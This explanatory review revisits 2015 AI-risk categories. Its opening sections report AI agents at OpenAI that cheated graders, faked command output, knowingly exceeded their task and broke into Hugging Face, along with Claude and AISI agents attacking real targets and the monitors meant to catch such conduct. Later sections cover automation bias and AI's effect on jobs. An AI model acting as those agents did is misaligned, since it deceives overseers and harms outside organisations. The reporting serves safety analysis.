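Many agents also gave up something for the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help others cheat. Recruiters often looked for agents with little computing budget left, though other agents persuaded at least one to volunteer while it still had a very large budget. This is hard to explain if each agent was simply trying to maximise its own score. It seems more likely that the agents learned a habit of cooperation in training, although METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

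### What six days could establish

METR's account matters because it examines the agents' reasoning in detail and OpenAI did not write it. Two METR staff and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI provided transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. It said it had redacted nothing in them, though most were missing a small amount of activity. OpenAI also answered questions and raised METR's computing limits.

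OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the first warnings in May and the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions left out the company's response. The investigators could not run the research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR acknowledged considering how its wording might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

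Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so METR gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One failed to make clear that a change submitted to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding title was malicious. METR found no evidence that its analysis agents lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

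Even the command records, which were the best evidence in the PocketOS case, were not fully reliable. At least 96 transcripts contained false entries, because agents had found ways to fake the output of commands. The false entries METR found were small, obvious tests, although successful forgeries would be harder to find. In the entries it found, the agents nearly always said they were trying to fool the automatic grader rather than people.

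METR has asked for much broader access in future, including permission to run the models involved and examine their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The main findings don't depend on the subtler classifications. OpenAI and METR agree about the message board and the impossible tasks. They also agree that the agents knew they were out of bounds and that the attack was useless. Hugging Face had independently described an intrusion that matches their accounts.

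### Other tests that reached real targets

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six were involved in the incidents (quoted in Willison, 2026), or about one in 23,500. This figure does not measure how often Claude would attack a real target if it had the chance, because most runs may not have given it that chance.

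Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment. When Claude found real systems, it treated them as part of the exercise and broke in with basic techniques. A person told the same thing might have done the same. But *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the models involved, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research prototype, behaved differently from one another once evidence emerged that the targets were real. The false briefing explains how the incidents began, but perhaps not everything each model did afterwards.

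The UK's AISI had a different problem between 25 and 28 July, when its agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do. All the agents' attempts failed and AISI knew of no harm, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026).

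AISI noticed the activity when unusual amounts of data left its systems. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. That is a gap in the instructions, but it is hard to see why an agent solving a security puzzle would need to be told not to attack outsiders. AISI also saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Such behaviours would be odd if the agents had assumed that everything was allowed.

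Engineers can prevent a repeat of Anthropic's accident by checking the network connection and describing the environment accurately. AISI can write clearer rules. Neither step would have been enough at OpenAI, where agents wrote that they were going beyond their task and then continued. They got out through flaws that nobody at the company had known about, rather than through an environment left open by mistake. OpenAI did make this much easier by letting all of the agents share one server and one set of login details.

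### Accident or warning shot

There is a reasonable case for treating the break-in as a laboratory accident. OpenAI never meant to release the research model. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous security work, and it allowed some agents far more computing power than a customer would get. The known damage was limited. OpenAI's technical report describes an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages between agents happened to coincide. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, the security researcher Nathan Hamiel urged colleagues to keep the incident in perspective, while accepting that AI was making real progress in offensive security (*Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, 2026).

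Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators wondered whether that summer's incidents were publicity stunts. That is hard to believe in OpenAI's case, because the company locked away the research model, paused training on models intended for release and put its largest planned training run of this type on hold.

OpenAI's summary called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. One of METR's investigators wrote on Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last such warning. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the incident implied.

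The word "outlier" describes the attack's size better than its causes. OpenAI admits that a large collection of tasks will almost inevitably include some impossible ones, and developers train agents to persist because customers want them to. Agents built a message board in May and, after OpenAI erased it, built another in July. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that these models generally tended to improvise such channels. The main ingredients of the incident came together again within a day of the restart, which would be unlikely if it had required a rare coincidence.

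The argument about safeguards is stronger. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. A hundredfold reduction would still leave 12 of the 1,200 agents on the message board, and it took only one agent to start the board and one to find the login details. But a group of 12 would have had far less to share, so the danger might have fallen by more than a hundredfold.

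OpenAI also calculated that its current monitor, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company had used the incident to make its monitors better at catching this behaviour. The alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. Under a new OpenAI rule that directly addresses the mistake of 27 June, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

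Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported researchers' view that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The July events support this view, since OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about on 5 and 6 July and the agents found others within days. The incident is strong evidence that a closed test environment can't be the only safeguard used to keep capable agents off the internet, though it is weak evidence that OpenAI's ordinary products would attack another company.

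### Stopping, asking and losing control

An agent that followed the 2015 advice to stop and "ask for directions" would have reported that its task seemed impossible. But in OpenAI's test, it would have had nobody to ask and earned no credit for reporting this. OpenAI now trains models with graders that reward identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

With the invented numbers from the earlier calculation, an agent that has no chance of solving a task honestly does better by cheating unless the grader catches at least 49% of cheats (0.95/1.95). If the agent gets a reward of 0.2 for stopping safely, the grader has to catch only 38%. But the agent then also does better by stopping whenever its chance of honest success is below 20%, so it will abandon some difficult tasks that it could have solved. A developer who wants agents to make discoveries will be tempted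 to keep that reward small. OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model went ahead without permission, suggests that the problem was still unsolved two months after the break-in.

The remark that a dangerous system need not be particularly intelligent fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's. Claude needed only basic techniques and an open connection. OpenAI's agents found several previously unreported flaws, which took considerable skill, and combined their work in ways a single agent could not have managed. They were still far from superintelligent, since they misjudged their own grader, got in one another's way and spent days attacking a company that had nothing they needed.

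Dietterich and Horvitz presented their five classes as "near-term challenges" and put loss of control among the "longer-term concerns about AI", though they asked researchers to study both at the same time. Within eleven years, near-term failures caused a temporary loss of control at OpenAI. Training had rewarded cheating, which is a Sorcerer's Apprentice failure. The package server had ordinary software flaws, and the staff who received the June alert misjudged the situation. Dietterich and Horvitz's interest in "other pathways" was therefore well founded, and so was their advice to work on the five classes, since progress on any of these faults might have prevented the break-in.

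## Shared control: driver assistance, medical AI and automation bias

The fourth risk on the October 2015 list was shared autonomy, in which an inattentive person, such as a pilot relying on an autopilot, suddenly has to take over from a machine. Dietterich and Horvitz thought AI could help by anticipating when a person would have to take control and giving them the information they needed.

Their examples involve control that shifts within seconds. Psychologists use a broader term, **automation bias**, for people's tendency to accept a machine's output or action without checking it enough. This can happen without a handover, as when a doctor who makes every decision follows bad advice from a computer, or a programmer approves a change without reading it.

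### The Key Largo crash

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to act. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). It ran a stop sign where the road ended in a T and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2025). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. She died, and he was severely injured.

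At that speed a car covers about 28 metres a second, so a driver who looks down for three seconds travels more than 80 metres.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages (Reuters, *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash*, 2025). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. The jurors found that the technology had enabled McGee to take his eyes off the road and had failed to warn him that the road was ending (The Indiana Lawyer, *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*). They also found that Tesla had let drivers turn the system on when they were not on highways (Autobody News, *Tesla Ordered to Pay Part of $329M Award in Autopilot Verdict*).

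The two sides also disagree about how much Tesla owes. Michigan Public (2025) reported that a pre-trial agreement limited punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Tesla counts only its own share of the compensation, about $43 million, which would reduce the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs count all $129 million, which would raise the limit to $387 million and leave the jury's award unchanged.

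Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla then went to a federal appeals court, where the plaintiffs said in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not any defect in the car (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). It has also pointed out that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

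One verdict isn't enough to judge how dangerous Autopilot is in general, and this one could still be overturned on appeal. The crash also differs from the accidents that worried Dietterich and Horvitz. In those accidents, pilots took control and then made mistakes because they had misunderstood the situation. McGee was already controlling the car's speed, but he wasn't looking at the road.

### Other crashes with inattentive drivers

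McGee's inattention was not unusual. In April 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed an investigation of Autopilot after reviewing 956 crashes. It excluded about half, for reasons such as another driver being at fault or the records lacking detail. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The investigators found 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it had been visible for at least ten. Most drivers braked or steered late or not at all.

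NHTSA linked foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes. It concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving. The investigation found the same kind of failure many times, but it did not compare crash rates with and without Autopilot, so it can't establish whether people crash more often when using it.

In an older crash, a test driver's inattention combined with bad engineering. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator had been looking at her phone. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. Once it detected an emergency, it delayed braking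 for one second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms. The audible alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond.

Uber could have built the remedy that Dietterich and Horvitz suggested. The software had several seconds to warn the operator of something ahead that it could not identify. It's less clear that such a warning was possible in Key Largo, where the system may not have detected that the road was ending.

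### Taxis without a driver

Waymo, a sister company of Google, avoids the problem by leaving the driver's seat empty, so nobody in the car has to supervise it or take over. Waymo calculated that in 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, its cars had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas.

That is a large difference, but Waymo produced the comparison itself, and it depends on estimates of how often people crash on similar roads. It also can't show much about deaths, because the US average is roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and at that rate 127 million miles would produce only about 1.5. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the handover either. Waymo's cars carry more kinds of sensor than Tesla's and drive only in areas the company has prepared for, so they might have been safer even with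 an inattentive person at the wheel.

Driverless cars still ask people for help, but those people work remotely. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent remote staff so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Stopping is much safer than carrying on at 62 mph, and the remote worker doesn't have to react within a second. But a company that relies on a few people to help many cars can run short of staff when all the cars need help at once.

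### Doctors when the software is off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The doctor keeps control throughout, so the software never hands control to a confused person.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. Four Polish clinics introduced the software in late 2021, and from then on, whether an examination used it depended on the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 procedures with the new system. Each of the 19 doctors had performed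 more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the rate on days without it was 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain.

Other things changed as well. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with the software. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for every possible effect of a busier clinic and a different mix of patients.

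Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days with the software on, which is also below the original 28.4% and is a further reason for caution. An earlier trial of the same product had found a relative improvement of about 20%. If the software had worked that well and nothing else had changed, the rate should have been about 34%. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Over-reliance could also have made the doctors less careful with the software on, and the gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance.

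A larger study from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it and finally without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients in the first phase, 26.7% in the second and 27.2% in the last. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. Their final rate did not differ significantly from their first once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

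The two results are compatible. The Polish doctors switched between assisted and unassisted work during the same weeks, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software before their last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may disappear once doctors stop using the software. In that case, the Polish doctors had got into the habit of watching less closely rather than lost a skill.

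The studies also counted different things. In Poland the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, going from 0.062 to 0.063 per colonoscopy. The doctors there may mainly have missed small growths, many of which would not have counted under the Norwegian measure. The Norwegian study was too small to rule out a modest loss of skill among experienced doctors. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his colleagues in Poland called for randomised trials. Neither study measured whether patients later developed more cancer.

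### Doctors who receive bad advice

The evidence is stronger that wrong advice misleads doctors while they are using AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six invented cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half the doctors unaltered recommendations and gave the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

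Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That difference is averaged over all the cases, including three in which both groups received good advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the cases that contained them.

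The doctors were free to ignore ChatGPT, but about 70% in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. In the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned the errors so that a trained doctor should be able to identify them.

The trial was small, and the doctors couldn't examine the patient or order a test, as they normally could in practice. Half the cases contained a planted error, so the trial didn't measure how often ChatGPT makes such errors unprompted. Both groups also had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether doctors would do better without it. Suppose good advice raises a doctor's score by 10 points over no advice, and bad advice leaves it 28 points below the score with good advice. The doctor then gains on average as long as fewer than about 36% (10/28) of the recommendations are bad. Software that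 helps most patients can therefore still harm some of them through automation bias.

The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, while incorrect advice reduced their accuracy to significantly below the baseline. The review also found that junior doctors and non-specialists, who have the most to gain from the help, agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when the output is hard to check.

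### Reviewing code that agents write

Programmers face a similar problem on a larger scale. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually checks before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025 a software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

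The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. A reviewer who wanted to read everything would therefore have faced roughly three and a half times as much code.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. People still approved about half of pull requests without commenting. Meanwhile, the share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

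Yet the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change, usually a sign that something had gone wrong, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code than to open a new feature. If the missing human reviews had been catching many serious faults, one would expect some increase.

Reverts are an incomplete measure of quality, though. He and colleagues estimated that reverts per developer grew to about 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests per developer grew to 1.8 times, so reverts made up a smaller share of the total. Developers also can't revert a faulty change until someone notices the fault, which may take longer when fewer people read the code. The researchers had no data on service failures, security flaws or how hard the code will be to maintain. They conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, and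 their evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

Automation bias does not explain all of this. Reviewers had more code than they had time to read. The company also deliberately sent some changes through AI review and automatic approval, and a reviewer may have good reason to approve a simple change without a comment. When people did review AI-written code, they left about 9% more comments than on comparable code from the same author, so they were not simply approving it without scrutiny.

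### Handovers and misplaced trust

Shared autonomy has caused harm in ordinary use, and road deaths make it the most serious so far of the first four classes in the October list. Harm is harder to establish in medicine, where the studies measured missed adenomas and scores on invented cases, and in programming, where the study found no clear damage. All three fields have enough users that a small rise in mistakes could affect many people.

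Dietterich and Horvitz were right that inattention is the underlying problem, but they described its consequences too narrowly. The pilots in their example took over and then misjudged the situation, whereas in Key Largo and in most of the crashes NHTSA analysed, the driver reacted late or not at all. The doctors and programmers were in charge all along and had minutes or hours to think, so a warning about rapid changes of control would not have led anyone to look for problems in their work.

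The narrower description also affects which remedy can work. A driver-assistance system can alert the driver when it loses track of the lane, but a language model that confidently states a wrong diagnosis gives the doctor no such warning.

### Whether warnings help

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added more prominent warnings and further checks on whether the driver was paying attention. Four months later NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars had continued to crash. The stronger alerts may have prevented some crashes, but they did not solve the problem.

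A trial in medicine had a better result. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes 72 doctors with training in AI who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which again contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a rating of each recommendation, with a coloured traffic light, that averaged the judgement of three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

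This is close to what Dietterich and Horvitz had in mind, because the traffic light directs a doctor's attention to the case that needs it. The gain is about half the 14 points that doctors lost to faulty advice in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT. The task may have been easier than it would be in a hospital, because the researchers planted the errors in one model's advice and the other three models had a good chance of disagreeing. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar text may make the same one, so the light would stay green.

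Explanations have a weaker record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concluded that explaining an AI system's output does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases people's trust in wrong recommendations. Training wasn't enough to prevent automation bias in the 2025 trial either, even though every doctor had spent 20 hours learning about AI and its errors.

For code, he and colleagues recommend a less technical measure. Companies would set targets for how much human review they do and how thorough it is, alongside their targets for output, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without review. This would stop a company from assuming that someone has read code when nobody has, though it wouldn't make a tired reviewer more attentive.

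### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name. Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The supplier must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system. An organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

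These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as software that screens job applicants, and from August 2027 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

Awareness of a bias is a weak requirement, given how the trained doctors in Pakistan performed. The Act sets no limit on how much worse people may do when the advice is wrong. It also leaves out much of what this section covers. The rules for AI in cars come mainly from separate vehicle legislation, and the Act does not class an ordinary coding agent as a high-risk system, even if people read very little of the code it writes.

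## Jobs and wages: young workers in occupations exposed to AI

The fifth risk on the October 2015 list was the effect of automation on jobs and on who gets the wealth. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that AI-based automation was "at least partially responsible" for the growing gap between economic output per person and median wages. They made no forecast about jobs, writing only that researchers needed to understand how AI affects the distribution of jobs, and that economic policy might ensure that the gains were "broadly shared".

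### The gap between output and wages

The median wage is what the worker in the middle of the pay scale earns, and it can stay the same while the average rises. Suppose five people earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $100,000. Their average is $50,000 and their median is $40,000. If the best-paid person's income rises to $150,000, the average rises to $60,000 but the median stays at $40,000. Median wages in the United States had grown more slowly than output per person for decades before 2015.

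Automation can cause this by making a company's owners and most skilled staff richer while reducing demand for everyone else's work. So can weaker unions, competition from imports, and employers spending more on health insurance and less on wages. Dietterich and Horvitz cited *The Second Machine Age*, a 2014 book in which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee argued that digital technology was helping to widen the gap. The book's argument was about computers in general, and the gap had begun to grow long before the AI products of 2015 existed.

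Later research strengthened the case against automation, but not against AI. In 2022 Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that automation accounted for 50–70% of the changes in the US wage structure between 1980 and 2016. The workers whose relative wages fell had specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. But the technology was mainly industrial robots, specialised machinery and conventional software, which follow rules that people have written. Acemoglu and Restrepo were also explaining why some groups' wages fell behind others', which is related to, but different from, the gap between output and the median wage.

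Technology alone doesn't determine wage inequality, either. In 2023 David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew showed that after the pandemic, US employers who were short of staff had to compete for low-paid workers. Pay at the bottom rose so fast that it reversed at least a quarter of the increase since 1980 in the gap between high and low earners, without any cut in automation. The 2015 claim is therefore reasonable without the word "AI-based", but had little evidence behind it as written.

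### Six years of payroll records

The other half of the paragraph, about the distribution of jobs, became much easier to study once language models were in wide use. Brynjolfsson himself leads the best-known attempt. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for US employers. They first published the paper in August 2025 and most recently revised it in August 2026. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month.

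Brynjolfsson and his colleagues decided which jobs AI might affect mainly by using ratings from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. In that paper, GPT-4 rated whether a language model could at least halve the time each of an occupation's tasks takes. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone, and half if it would need extra software. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four in the first category and four in the second, would score 0.4 + 0.2, or 0.6. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by this score. Software development and customer service are among the most exposed, and manual work and cleaning are among the least.

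They found no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4%. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Employment among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

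The decline came mostly from employers hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing them. It was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them. Anthropic publishes data on which occupations' tasks people bring to Claude, and on whether they hand the task over or work on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that occupations one standard deviation higher on handing tasks over had about 10% less growth in young workers' employment. For workers over 40, working on tasks with the model was associated with slightly higher employment.

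Their suggested explanation is that language models are good at knowledge that people have written down, which is much of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced staff also know things from the job that no textbook contains. The explanation fits the pattern, but so far the evidence for it is indirect.

Base pay followed much the same trend in exposed jobs as in other jobs. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so they could hide some effect on pay. The 2015 article mentioned a loss in wages, but the loss that appears in these records is in hiring.

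### How the comparison works, and what could fool it

An imaginary company has 100 young people in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. Interest rates rise, and the company cuts both groups by 10%, to 90. If AI then eliminates a fifth of the remaining exposed jobs, 72 are left. The exposed group has shrunk by 28%, but it is only 20% smaller than the other group (1 − 72/90). That 20% is the effect of AI alone, because higher interest rates reduced both groups equally.

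Older workers in the same exposed jobs provide a second check. If they had also lost a fifth of their positions relative to their colleagues, the cause might simply have been that customers were buying less of what those jobs produce. When only young workers see such a decline, the cause must be something that particularly affects beginners.

Factors other than AI might also reduce young workers' employment in exposed occupations. If a company hired too many graduates for its exposed jobs in 2021, raising their number from 100 to 125, a return to 100 would be a 20% fall even if AI had no effect. Remote work could make it harder to train beginners in office jobs, which tend to be exposed. The effect of higher interest rates would also look like an effect of AI if they hurt exposed occupations more than others.

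Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tried to adjust for several of these rival explanations. The table compares the change in young people's employment between the most and least exposed groups of occupations, in firms that appear in the data from 2018. The ranges are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Shortfall, percentage points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 10.8 to 25.0 |
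| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 9.8 to 25.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 6.2 to 24.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | −1.3 to 19.5 |
| All three | 8.0 | −3.2 to 19.2 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the estimate, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, are mostly not exposed to AI. Adjusting for education halves the estimate and makes it uncertain whether there is any effect. This lower figure is hard to interpret. Pandemic school closures may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case it is closer to the truth. But if AI replaces what people learn at university, adjusting for degrees removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

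Over-hiring is a weaker explanation. The most exposed jobs gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020. They had lost that gain by November 2022, and then lost about 17 points more. A correction after a hiring boom should have stopped near the old level.

The comparison within firms has turned out to be the weakest part of the study. Early versions led with an estimate that compared exposed jobs with other jobs in the same firm, which removes anything that affects all of a firm's jobs equally. By that measure, the decline was 13% in data up to July 2025 and 16% in data up to September. In a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, the same three economists reported that this decline became noticeable only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. After they improved their data processing, the within-firm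 estimates changed more than the raw ones, and now vary in precision from sample to sample. The August 2026 revision leads with the simpler 19% figure, which the economists say is a description, not an estimate of what AI caused.

ADP's clients also differ from the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs for young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the margin of error includes zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps are similar, at 23.1 points in the ADP sample and 21.3 in the survey. The two sources differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing much faster than other jobs. Some of that reflects changes in how the Census Bureau weights its answers. It could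 also mean that young people who would once have joined a bank or a software company found office work at a hospital or a school instead.

### Studies that find little or nothing

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the whole US labour market and has repeatedly found no disruption. It examines whether the mix of occupations is changing faster than it did when computers and then the internet arrived, and whether people from exposed occupations are staying unemployed for longer. Thirty-three months after ChatGPT's release, it had found neither, according to Clubic's *L'IA n'a pas détruit le marché du travail*. An October 2026 update still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

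Yale's finding and the payroll study's can both be true. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11% fall in those jobs therefore reduces total employment by at most 0.1 × 0.57 × 0.11, or about 0.6%, which would hardly show in a measure of the whole workforce. So Yale's work is weak evidence about graduates, though it is good evidence against mass unemployment.

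The Danish evidence is a more direct challenge. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked large surveys on chatbot use to government records of earnings and hours worked. They compared changes over time between workers who adopted chatbots and workers who didn't, and did the same for workplaces. Most employers in the exposed occupations had introduced chatbots in some way, and workers said the tools made them more productive, but earnings and hours did not change. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects larger than 2% after two years, according to its abstract. This held for heavy users, for workplaces that had invested substantially and for early-career jobs.

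The comparison of workers could miss what the US study found, because people who were never hired can't appear among workers who adopted a chatbot. The comparison of workplaces is harder to dismiss, because a firm that stopped hiring beginners should show fewer hours. Timing may explain part of the conflict, since the US decline inside firms became noticeable only in 2024. Denmark may also be different from the US. The content of jobs there did change, as employers added tasks such as overseeing AI and connecting it to other systems, according to a summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. Some workers who used chatbots moved to better-paid occupations, but too few to shift average earnings.

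Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined US unemployment in June, July and August 2026 because they thought companies might by then be using enough AI for its effects to show. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change the result. Fairlie and Wu did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that allow remote work, and remote work is one of the rival explanations for the payroll findings.

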